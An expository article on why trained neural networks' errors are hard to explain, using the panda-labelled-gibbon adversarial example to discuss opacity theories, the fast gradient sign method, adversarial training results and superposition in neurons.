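# Why it is hard to explain a neural network's errors: the black-box problem

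## In what sense a trained network is a black box

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph that an image classifier had correctly labelled a panda. The changes to the pixels were too small for a person to see, but the classifier labelled the altered photograph a gibbon.

The classifier was a neural network, a kind of program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. The researchers could copy it, print out every number in it and rerun it as often as they liked, but they could not read the reason for the wrong answer in those numbers. This is the black-box problem. A black box here is a system whose outputs anyone can observe but whose reasons for them nobody can read, even with all its numbers available. This condition is called opacity. Researchers disagree about whether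 they can overcome it, and some doubt that they need to.

### What a network consists of

The network in the panda case is GoogLeNet, which set a new state of the art in a 2014 competition to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes its construction. The network takes in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, so it receives a picture of a panda as a list of 150,528 numbers.

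The units that process this list are neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple function σ:

$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

In GoogLeNet, σ leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, if a neuron has weights of 2 and −3 and no bias, inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, which the neuron passes on. Swapping the inputs gives 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1, so the neuron passes on zero. A neuron's output is called its activation. Activations differ from picture to picture, while the weights stay the same.

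Neurons sit in layers. The first layer works on the pixels and each later layer works on the results of earlier ones. GoogLeNet has 22 layers with weights, and the last of them produces 1,000 scores, one for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores z into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_{1000}}}$$

With only three classes and scores of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities would be about 88 per cent, 12 per cent and under 1 per cent. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. Szegedy and Liu's team list layer sizes that add up to about 6.8 million weights. The network applies the same weights at many positions in the picture, so classifying one picture takes about 1.5 billion multiplications and additions.

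Nobody chose those 6.8 million values. People decide how many layers there are and how they connect, and training does the rest. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the usual procedure. The network starts with arbitrary weights and receives pictures whose correct labels are on record. A loss function measures how far its answers fall from those labels. For each weight the learning algorithm computes how the loss L would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

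$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After many such corrections, the developers test the network on pictures that were not used in training, and if it does well enough, they put it to use. None of this requires anyone to know what a particular weight is for.

### Why the numbers are not the reason

Suppose a bank uses a hand-written program with a line that refuses any applicant whose yearly income is below 20,000. A clerk enters a monthly salary by mistake, and the program refuses a well-paid applicant. A programmer can explain the refusal by pointing to that line, and can also use it to work out which other applicants the same mistake would affect.

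GoogLeNet differs from this program in more than size. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) uses an example that separates size from opacity. In 1977 the mathematicians Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, with the help of a program that checked 1,834 basic cases and ran for over a month. No human can check the proof step by step. Yet Appel and Haken knew what the program was doing at every moment, because it searched for a colouring as they would have, only faster. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network trained to recognise maps that four colours can fill, with a perfect record on its tests. An observer could tell which map the network was processing but not how it was judging that map, because nobody knows what procedure the weights carry out. In Duede and Davey's terms, the weights are open to inspection, but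 nobody can survey them.

According to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), a trained network is fully transparent mathematically, since it is one long formula that anyone can write out. But the formula lacks a translation into terms from its subject, such as fur, ears or the outline of an animal, that would let a person see how its parts contribute to the answer.

Hand-written software can also be hard to explain. Climate models grow over decades as programmers add new parts and patch them with fixes that have no basis in theory and that nobody fully understands afterwards. So *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) probably goes too far in treating black-box opacity as specific to machine learning. Trained networks are still more opaque, though. A programmer added each patch to the climate model to repair a particular fault, which someone may remember, whereas a weight in GoogLeNet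 has its value because that value helped lower the loss in combination with millions of other weights that were changing at the same time.

### Kinds of opacity, and the one that publication leaves

People call a system opaque for largely unrelated reasons, and Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three. A company or a state may keep the system secret. The people it affects may lack the training to read code. The third reason is that mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions at once does not match human reasoning, which proceeds in a few steps and uses concepts people can name. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy about the network itself, though the training data may stay private, and education addresses the lack of expertise. Neither removes the mismatch, so the engineers who built a network can be as unable to explain one of its errors as anyone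 else.

The most widely used definition of opacity predates this debate and was written for computer simulations in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Whether a network is opaque therefore depends on which elements count as relevant. If they are the weights and activations, GoogLeNet was never opaque to the people who had it on their computers. Zednik (2019) applied the definition to machine learning in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, where a relevant element is one that a person can cite to explain the output. In many networks the better candidates are features, the properties of the input that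 the network detects and uses. These do not correspond neatly to single weights (a network can spread one feature over many neurons). On this reading, GoogLeNet is opaque to someone who knows every weight but none of the features.

Under this definition, opacity also depends on the person and the time, so a network that is opaque today may not remain so. Zednik interprets even Humphreys's "impossible" as a practical limit of time, money and computing power, which better tools can ease. The definition is therefore compatible with both hopeful and sceptical positions on neural networks.

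Humphreys attributed opacity to processes too fast and too complex for people to follow. The philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), objects that speed is irrelevant, since even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet anyone can examine it afterwards. Slowing the process down would not help much. At one operation per second, day and night, a person would need more than 47 years to work through GoogLeNet's 1.5 billion operations for one picture. They would then have the label "gibbon" and a long list of sums, but still not know how the steps had combined to produce the label.

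Creel divides transparency according to what a person knows about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of a particular run, including its hardware and data. Having one kind does not guarantee having another. Run transparency matters for some errors that studying the algorithm would not reveal. In telescopes carried by balloons, for example, cosmic rays flip single bits in memory and corrupt the data.

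Run transparency is possible for the panda, because the researchers had the altered picture and the network and could repeat the run exactly. Structural transparency is disputed. Creel allows that in a small network one can trace every neuron's response to a picture and in that sense know how the code works, whereas Duede and Davey hold that a trained network lacks structural transparency because nobody knows the algorithm that the code is supposed to implement. They agree that functional transparency is missing, since the algorithm that GoogLeNet learned is unknown, even though the one that trained it is in the textbooks. So even when the weights are public, one can inspect every step without knowing the rule that the steps add up to, which is the mismatch Burrell describes.

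Some philosophers reply that users don't need the rule, because a system's track record and the methods around it can show that it is reliable. Duede and Davey themselves give an example from mathematics, where an opaque network may propose a proof and a transparent proof-checker can confirm it. Such a checker catches a wrong answer, but explaining why the network produced it requires examining the network.

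### Four things that "why" can mean

The question "Why did the network call the panda a gibbon?" combines several questions, and a correct answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

People often want to know what in the input caused an error. The panda case is unusually easy because the experimenters changed only the pixels, so that change must have caused the error. We still don't know which aspect of the change mattered, and for most errors there is no nearly identical input that the network classified correctly. One common tool is the heatmap, which is made by working backwards through the layers to mark the pixels that contributed most to a label. Zednik illustrates its use with an old and probably apocryphal story of a network that was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones but learned to detect the weather instead, because all the friendly tanks had been photographed in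 sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud. A heatmap would presumably have marked the sky. But networks are good at picking up patterns that have no name, and a heatmap helps only if the marked pixels look like something a person recognises.

An engineer who wants to repair the network needs to know which neurons responded differently to the altered picture, what those neurons normally respond to, and through which later neurons the difference reached the gibbon score. A list of all the activations contains the answer, but someone still has to find the activations that mattered.

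We may also be unable to say what in training made the network behave this way. Stein and Raidl call this learning opacity and distinguish it from prediction opacity, which concerns the finished network. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports that Boge similarly distinguishes opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties of training. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones. Each correction starts from weights produced by earlier corrections, which creates feedback. The outcome also depends on the particular training data. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a network without these properties would no longer learn in the same way. Their argument rests on a comparison with complex systems in nature and concerns training as a whole,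 so it does not rule out tracing a specific error to a specific gap in the training pictures.

Finally, the question may be about a contrast: why gibbon and not panda? Zednik gives the example of a handwritten digit that a network reads as a 2 rather than a 7. The formula for the probabilities shows why the contrast deserves separate treatment. Dividing one class's probability by another's leaves only the difference between their scores:

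$$\frac{p_{\text{gibbon}}}{p_{\text{panda}}} = e^{\,z_{\text{gibbon}} - z_{\text{panda}}}$$

Suppose the network detects fur, and fur adds 3 to the scores for both "gibbon" and the correct animal. Fur then helps explain why the label is "gibbon" rather than "bus", but not why it is "gibbon" rather than the correct animal. An explanation of the error has to name something that raised the "gibbon" score relative to the correct animal's score.

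### Faithful explanations and how to test them

Whichever question someone asks, the answer may be plausible but false. A soldier shown the tank network might have said that it went by the shape of the turret, and every correct label would have seemed to confirm this. A faithful explanation names what actually caused the output. This risk is greatest with post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has produced its output. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes many of these as attempts to build a second, intelligible model that mimics the results of the first. The second model can produce the same label through a different computation.

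Agreement with the output is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. An intervention gives better evidence. The investigator changes something inside the network and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If the explanation is that one neuron's high activation made the network label the panda a gibbon, the investigator can set that activation back to its value for the original photograph, leave the others as they are, recompute the later layers and see whether the gibbon score falls. Networks suit this kind of experiment because a computer can repeat a run exactly with only one number changed, which no one can do with a brain or a climate.

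If changing the neuron's activation leaves the label at "gibbon", the neuron may have had no influence, or other neurons may have carried the same signal and made up for the change. If the label returns to "panda", the neuron mattered, but this doesn't show that it represents what the explanation claims. Setting an activation to an arbitrary value can also damage the network and lower many scores at once. A demanding test therefore requires a narrow prediction made beforehand, for example that the change will return this image's label to "panda" and leave the labels of real gibbons unchanged.

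## The panda that was classified as a gibbon

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had made similar pictures a year before the altered panda, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They tested the common assumption in computer vision that a good classifier gives nearly identical pictures the same label, and it failed for every network they studied and every picture they tried. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples, and the term now covers any input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong.

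### The discovery in 2013

Their search started from a picture x and a wrong label l of the researchers' choice. It looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f give that label, while every one of the n pixel values stayed between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the researchers used a standard optimisation routine that repeatedly adjusts the picture to keep both the change and the network's loss for the label l small. They took photographs that AlexNet, an earlier classifier, had labelled correctly, and set l to "ostrich". AlexNet then labelled the altered photographs "ostrich", although the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065.

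Random changes do far less damage than deliberately chosen ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, chosen changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labeled about half of them correctly. The damage evidently depends on the direction of the change, meaning which pixels become brighter and which become darker in combination.

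Changes that fool one network can also fool another trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. They computed changes that fooled the first network, enlarged them to a size of 0.1 and tested the second network on the altered digits. It mislabelled 43 per cent of them, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same size.

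Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a number picked at random is almost never rational. A network's mistakes would then lie very close to every picture but be so rare that ordinary testing would almost never find them. Others blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, which might make their outputs jump unpredictably from one picture to the next.

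### One step instead of a search

Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2013 paper, replaced the search with a single step and demonstrated it on GoogLeNet. The network labelled the original photograph "panda" with a probability of 57.7 per cent. After the change, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3 per cent, according to the caption of a reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, a survey for radiologists.

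The change moved each of the 150,528 input values up or down by 0.007. On GoogLeNet's input scale this is the smallest difference that an ordinary digital image can store, one step on a scale of 256 levels. The researchers computed the directions with what they called the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

η (eta) is the change to the picture, x is the picture and y is its correct label, "panda". θ stands for all the network's weights, and J is the loss that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓJ is a list of slopes, one for each input value, that show how fast the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1 (or 0 if the slope is zero), and ε (epsilon) sets the size of the step. If ε is 0.007 and three input values have slopes of 0.3, −0.02 and 0,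 the method changes them by +0.007, −0.007 and 0.

Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase it. The same algorithm computes the slopes for both, so an attack takes little more computing than a single training correction.

The attacker can discard the sizes of the slopes because the only limit is on the largest change to any one value. If the cost rises in a straight line, its total increase is the sum of each slope multiplied by the change to that value. Each term is largest when its value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the cost, and even a value with a tiny slope adds to the total.

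### Why small changes could add up

Goodfellow and colleagues inferred from the success of this method that the networks were too linear, the opposite of what others had suspected. Their argument starts with a model that computes a single score as a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker adds η to the picture, the score becomes

$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

The best choice for raising the score is η = ε·sign(w), which increases every value with a positive weight and decreases every value with a negative one. No two contributions then cancel. If the n weights have an average size of m, ignoring their signs, the score rises by

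$$w^\top\eta = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

The largest change to any single pixel value stays at ε however big the picture is, but the shift in the score grows with n. For GoogLeNet's input size, n is 150,528, so with ε = 0.007 and an assumed average weight of 0.01, the shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5.

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is then ε·m·√n = 0.007 × 0.01 × 388, or about 0.03. After the softmax, a relative shift of 10.5 multiplies the odds of one label against another by about 38,000, while a shift of 0.03 changes them by about 3 per cent. This would explain why a network can withstand heavy random noise but fail after a small change in the right direction.

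The published percentages allow a rough comparison with the panda. "Gibbon" had at most 42.3 per cent before the change, and "panda" had at most 0.7 per cent after it, so the gibbon score must have risen by at least 5.3 relative to the panda score. A shift of 10.5 would be enough, but that figure is based on an average weight of 0.01, which is only an illustration. With 0.001 the shift would be about 1, which is too small. GoogLeNet also has no single list of 150,528 weights for "gibbon". The slopes of the gibbon score with respect to the pixels can serve as w, provided that they stay roughly constant between the original picture and the altered one.

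Goodfellow and colleagues thought this likely because of how people design networks. In GoogLeNet, a neuron's output rises in a straight line with its sum as long as the sum is positive. Designers prefer such neurons because they make networks easier to train. Even when designers use neurons whose response is more strongly curved, they tune the network so that those neurons mostly operate where the curve is nearly straight.

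### Evidence for the linear explanation

The clearest support comes from logistic regression, a classifier with only one weighted sum, for which the method finds the worst possible change of a given size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It mislabelled 1.6 per cent of the unaltered digits and 99 per cent of those altered with ε = 0.25, so adversarial examples require neither depth nor non-linearity. At the same ε, a maxout network (whose neurons output the largest of several weighted sums) mislabelled 89.4 per cent of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. These changes shift pixels by a quarter of the brightness range and are clearly visible, though people can still read the digits. We would expect from the formula that MNIST digits need a larger ε, because each has only 784 pixels.

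The researchers also tracked the class scores for a single digit as they increased ε. The scores for the ten classes changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, which would be unlikely if adversarial examples lay only in tiny pockets. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, confirmed this using far more directions. For 100 small colour photographs, they looked for the shortest change that would alter the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. The distances grew slowly and smoothly, and in an ordinary network the changes became noticeable only beyond about the fiftieth direction. When they sampled directions in between, they mostly found wrong labels at similar distances. Adversarial examples thus seem to fill broad regions close to ordinary pictures.

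Broad regions also help to explain why one network's adversarial examples work on another. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They tested a simple linear classifier on examples made for a maxout network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. For a model built from strongly non-linear units, which respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3 per cent. That is lower, as the hypothesis predicts, but still far above the roughly 11 per cent expected from guessing among nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this model also behaves partly like a linear one, but conceded that their hypothesis does not explain all the shared mistakes. The agreement may equally arise because some digits are easy for any classifier to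 confuse.

Theorists have since found adversarial examples even in untrained networks. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes a series of proofs that networks with random weights are approximately linear and that most inputs lie close to a point where the label changes.

### Evidence against it

The explanation depends on the slopes staying roughly constant between the original picture and the altered one. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A network built from neurons like GoogLeNet's consists of many linear pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches between zero and a positive output. Their algorithm finds every bend along a straight line between two pictures. If the linear explanation held exactly, it would find none between a picture and its adversarial version.

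Instead, Sotoudeh and Thakur found many bends, and more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. For normally trained networks, the median was 1.36 times as many bends in the attack direction as in a random one. The middle half of the cases ranged from 0.99 to 1.76 times as many, so in roughly a quarter of cases the attack direction had no more bends than a random one.

A count of bends is weak evidence by itself, since a bend can be too slight to matter. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged this and also compared the slopes. Along the line, the slopes differed from those at the original picture by more than 250 per cent on average, so the straight-line approximation was poor. They concluded that they had falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation. However, they tested small networks that classify digits and tiny photographs, not GoogLeNet. The attack can also succeed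 when the approximation is poor, because it needs the slopes at the starting point to give only a direction in which the cost keeps rising, not an accurate estimate of how fast it will rise.

Networks that resist attack are a more serious problem for the linearity explanation. If linearity were the weakness, these networks should be less linear than ordinary ones, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that they had up to five times fewer linear pieces. Paiton and colleagues likewise found that training against attacks flattens the boundaries between classes, which curve more in adversarial directions than in random ones. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that robust networks are almost linear over the distance of a typical attack, though somewhat less so in adversarial directions.

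*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) adds a measurement on 10,000 full-size photographs. It takes two slightly noisy copies of a picture and compares the loss at a point between them with the value a straight line would give. The difference was about a hundred times smaller in robust networks. Part of this reduction may have nothing to do with straightness, because a loss that hardly changes will also deviate little from a straight line.

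The formula ε·m·n suggests how linear networks can be either vulnerable or robust. The shift depends on how steep the slopes are, which is m, as well as on their staying constant. A network whose scores changed linearly but very gradually would be more linear than an ordinary one and also harder to attack. One of the two kinds of robust network in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* was trained with a direct penalty on steep slopes. So the weakness is probably that ordinary networks are too steep in too many directions. This correction leaves the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues intact but contradicts their statement that networks are "too linear".

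### Training against attacks, and how far it has come

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their method as a remedy. A linear classifier cannot give constant scores around each training picture and still tell the pictures apart, but a network with enough neurons in a hidden layer can. Ordinary training gives it no reason to do so. In adversarial training, the network therefore learns from altered pictures too, each with its correct label:

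$$\tilde J = \alpha\,J(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,J(\theta,x+\eta,y)$$

With α = 0.5, the ordinary and the altered picture count equally. The algorithm recomputes η as the weights change, so the altered pictures always target the current network. Training this way lowered the maxout network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2 per cent, which fits the calculation that random changes mostly cancel. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent.

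The 17.9 per cent error rate probably makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, calls adversarial training a brute-force solution that an attacker with more computing power can easily break. It also describes a side effect called gradient masking, in which training flattens the loss around a picture so that its slopes no longer give the attacker a useful direction, even though an equally small change would still produce a wrong label. The attacker can then compute the change on another network and use it against the defended one. The original experiment may show this effect. Changes computed on the undefended network caused the defended network to make errors in 19.6 per cent of cases, slightly more than changes computed on the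 defended network itself.

Researchers now use stronger tests. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. A picture counts as correct only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the same test for four classifiers on ImageNet, the task of sorting photographs into the 1,000 classes that GoogLeNet uses. CIFAR-10, the other collection in the table, contains tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the limit on the change in steps of 1/255 of the brightness range.

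| Classifier | Pictures | Limit per value | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% | RobustBench |
| Adversarially trained, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| First in the ranking, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| Best of the four | ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |

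The ImageNet test allows changes four times as large as those in the panda attack, which changed each value by one step. In this test, the attack changes the label of more than one in five photographs that the best of the four classifiers otherwise gets right. A classifier's measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit, since a better attack may lower it. The runner-up on CIFAR-10 scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack but 73.10 per cent when researchers adapted the attack to that classifier's defence.

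Making a model robust tends to lower its accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench labels 78.80 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, against 91.0 per cent for the best ordinary model. Some of that gap comes from differences in design, but robust ImageNet models also trail ordinary models of the same design by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Progress also seems to have slowed, since Bunzel found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024.

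A robust classifier may still place the boundary between two categories where people would not. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust classifiers confidently disagree, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched their choices on the pictures that targeted it about half the time, the rate expected by chance, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85 per cent of the time. Because these pictures were built to expose disagreement, they greatly overstate how often it occurs. But on the same pictures, 17 robust classifiers that were not used to produce them agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Adversarial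 training teaches a classifier to keep the same label when a training picture changes slightly, but it does not directly constrain the labels of pictures that differ more.

### What the method does not explain

Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers like GoogLeNet to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only for naturally occurring pictures. Anyone with GoogLeNet's weights can cause an error like the panda's at will, but that does not show what in the altered picture counted as evidence of a gibbon. In the worked example, the 150,528 changes each add about 0.00007 to the score on average, so no single pixel explains the error, and the pattern as a whole looks like noise. The adversarial pattern for the classifier of 3s and 7s is also hard to interpret, although that classifier has only one weight per pixel and the pattern consists of the signs of those weights. Goodfellow and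 colleagues observed that a person would not readily see what this pattern has to do with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

The method also doesn't explain why the new label was "gibbon" rather than one of the 998 other wrong labels. The published formula contains only the correct label, so it moves the picture away from "panda" without aiming for any other label. OpenAI describes the change as calculated to produce "gibbon", and an attacker can aim for a chosen label by changing the picture to lower the loss for that label. But if the researchers used the formula as printed, the network's weights determined which wrong label replaced "panda".

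Some labels may be easier to trigger than others. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, 45.3 per cent of its confident answers were "5" and none were "8". A CIFAR-10 network labelled about half of such inputs "frog" and none "airplane". Goodfellow and colleagues give no such count for GoogLeNet, so it is unclear whether that network gave the label "gibbon" unusually often.

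"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" does not trace the effect of the altered pixels through GoogLeNet's layers. The pixels may have contained patterns that occur in photographs of gibbons but that people cannot see. Alternatively, features unrelated to gibbons may have interfered with one another inside the network. The gradient cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it combines a pixel's effects along every route through the network into one number. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to know what the neurons along those routes respond to.

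## The case that opacity runs deep: meanings spread across neurons

Some of GoogLeNet's neurons are easy to describe. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the network, which they call InceptionV1, that respond to curves at a particular angle and one that responds to dogs' heads seen from any side. They looked up the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly and had a computer adjust a picture until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. For the curve neurons, they also set all the weights by hand, following their own account of how the detection works, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

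Neuron 4e:55 has no such description. It responds to the faces of cats, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. Olah and colleagues concluded that it was not detecting a subtle feature shared by all three, because the computer-made pictures contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated to people. Researchers reanalysed neuron 4e:55 in 2026, and the next section returns to it.

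Suppose an engineer traces a wrong label to high activity in neuron 4e:55. She can't tell from this whether the network detected a cat, a car, or a little of each. To explain the error in words, she has to name properties of the picture, and the neuron's activation doesn't correspond to any one property. If most neurons were like this, a wrong answer could result from thousands of such mixtures, and no one could get a short explanation from them.

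### More features than neurons

Olah and colleagues suspected that polysemantic neurons arise because a network spreads each feature over many neurons to fit more features into a layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement, which they call superposition. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a direction in this space, and the more strongly the feature is present, the further the point moves in that direction. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so if a layer represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap.

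The researchers built networks so small that they could choose the features themselves. Each input x was a list of feature values, most of them zero. The network had to compress the list into a shorter one, h, and then restore the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The columns of W are the features' directions, b is a list of biases, and ReLU, the function used in GoogLeNet's neurons, turns negative sums into zero. Training reduced the squared differences between the original and restored values, with more weight on features the researchers had marked as important.

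With five features and two dimensions, the network stored all five features when they were rare. When they were present most of the time, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. A version without the ReLU step never stored more features than it had dimensions.

### Five features in two dimensions

When the five features were equally important and each appeared in 5 per cent of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon, 72° apart. If each direction has length 1 and feature 1 points along the first axis, the directions are (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). To read a feature, the network multiplies each coordinate of the stored point by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adds the products. For two directions of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them.

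If only feature 2 is present, at full strength, feature 1 therefore still reads cos 72°, or 0.31. This false signal is called interference. Feature 5, the neighbour on the other side, contributes another 0.31, so feature 1 reads 0.62 when both neighbours are present. Features 3 and 4 contribute −0.81 each, which the ReLU step cuts to zero if nothing else is present.

The bias can remove part of the false signal. The last column gives the readings when the bias subtracts just enough to cancel one neighbour's contribution and the directions lengthen so that a real feature still reads 1.

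| Features present | Stored point | Reading of feature 1 | Reading with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | (0.62, 0) | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.59) | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1, at strength 0.3 | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 | 0 |

The bias removes the most common false signal, but it also hides weak features. Two neighbouring features active together still produce a false reading, and feature 3 can hide feature 1 even when feature 1 is at full strength. The trained networks used only a slight negative bias, which keeps more of both the false signal and the real one.

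Such mistakes add little error overall as long as features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, both neighbours of feature 1 occur together in one input out of 400. If each were present half the time, they would occur together in one input out of four, and dropping some features would work better. Real layers have more room than the pentagon. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the number of directions that fit into a space at nearly right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with hundreds of neurons could then store far more features than neurons, with only slight interference between any two.

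Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, but their experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition when doing so lowers the loss. It also suggests how interference could cause errors like the panda's, a possibility examined in a later section.

### Why inspecting neurons misleads

In the pentagon, the first stored number is 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for features 2 and 5. Someone who collected the inputs with the highest values would see feature 1 nearly every time and might call the number a detector for it. The other features would appear only among the weaker responses, which people seldom examine. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy network that computed the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Many of its neurons gave one feature a large weight and others smaller ones. The researchers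 noted that neurons in language models, too, often seem to respond to one feature at their strongest activations and to a mix of features at lower ones.

A convincing description of a neuron may not reflect anything special about it. Shi and colleagues report a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi's group on the language model BERT, in which people looked for a pattern in the sentences that most activated a single coordinate. They found one in 80 per cent of cases. They also found one in 82 per cent of cases for random directions, which nobody had reason to think meaningful, and in 14 per cent for sentences picked at random. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text.

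OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) tried to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an earlier language model. GPT-4 wrote a short description of the text that activated each neuron, then predicted the neuron's activations from that description alone. The score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that neurons in layer 10 had an average score of 0.147, and that a score of 0.718 was higher than the scores of roughly 98.5 per cent of neurons.

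These figures partly reflect GPT-4's limits, since people wrote better descriptions than it did. But high scores were also unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether each neuron responded to all texts about the stated concept and to no others, and whether the concept influenced the model's behaviour through that neuron. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had "little to no causal efficacy".

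OpenAI suggested that some neurons may be "impossible to describe succinctly", because they represent many concepts at once or a single concept for which people have no word. This is close to the claim that some outputs have no short reason behind them. But a low score for GPT-4's description of a neuron could mean either that no short description exists or that GPT-4 failed to find it.

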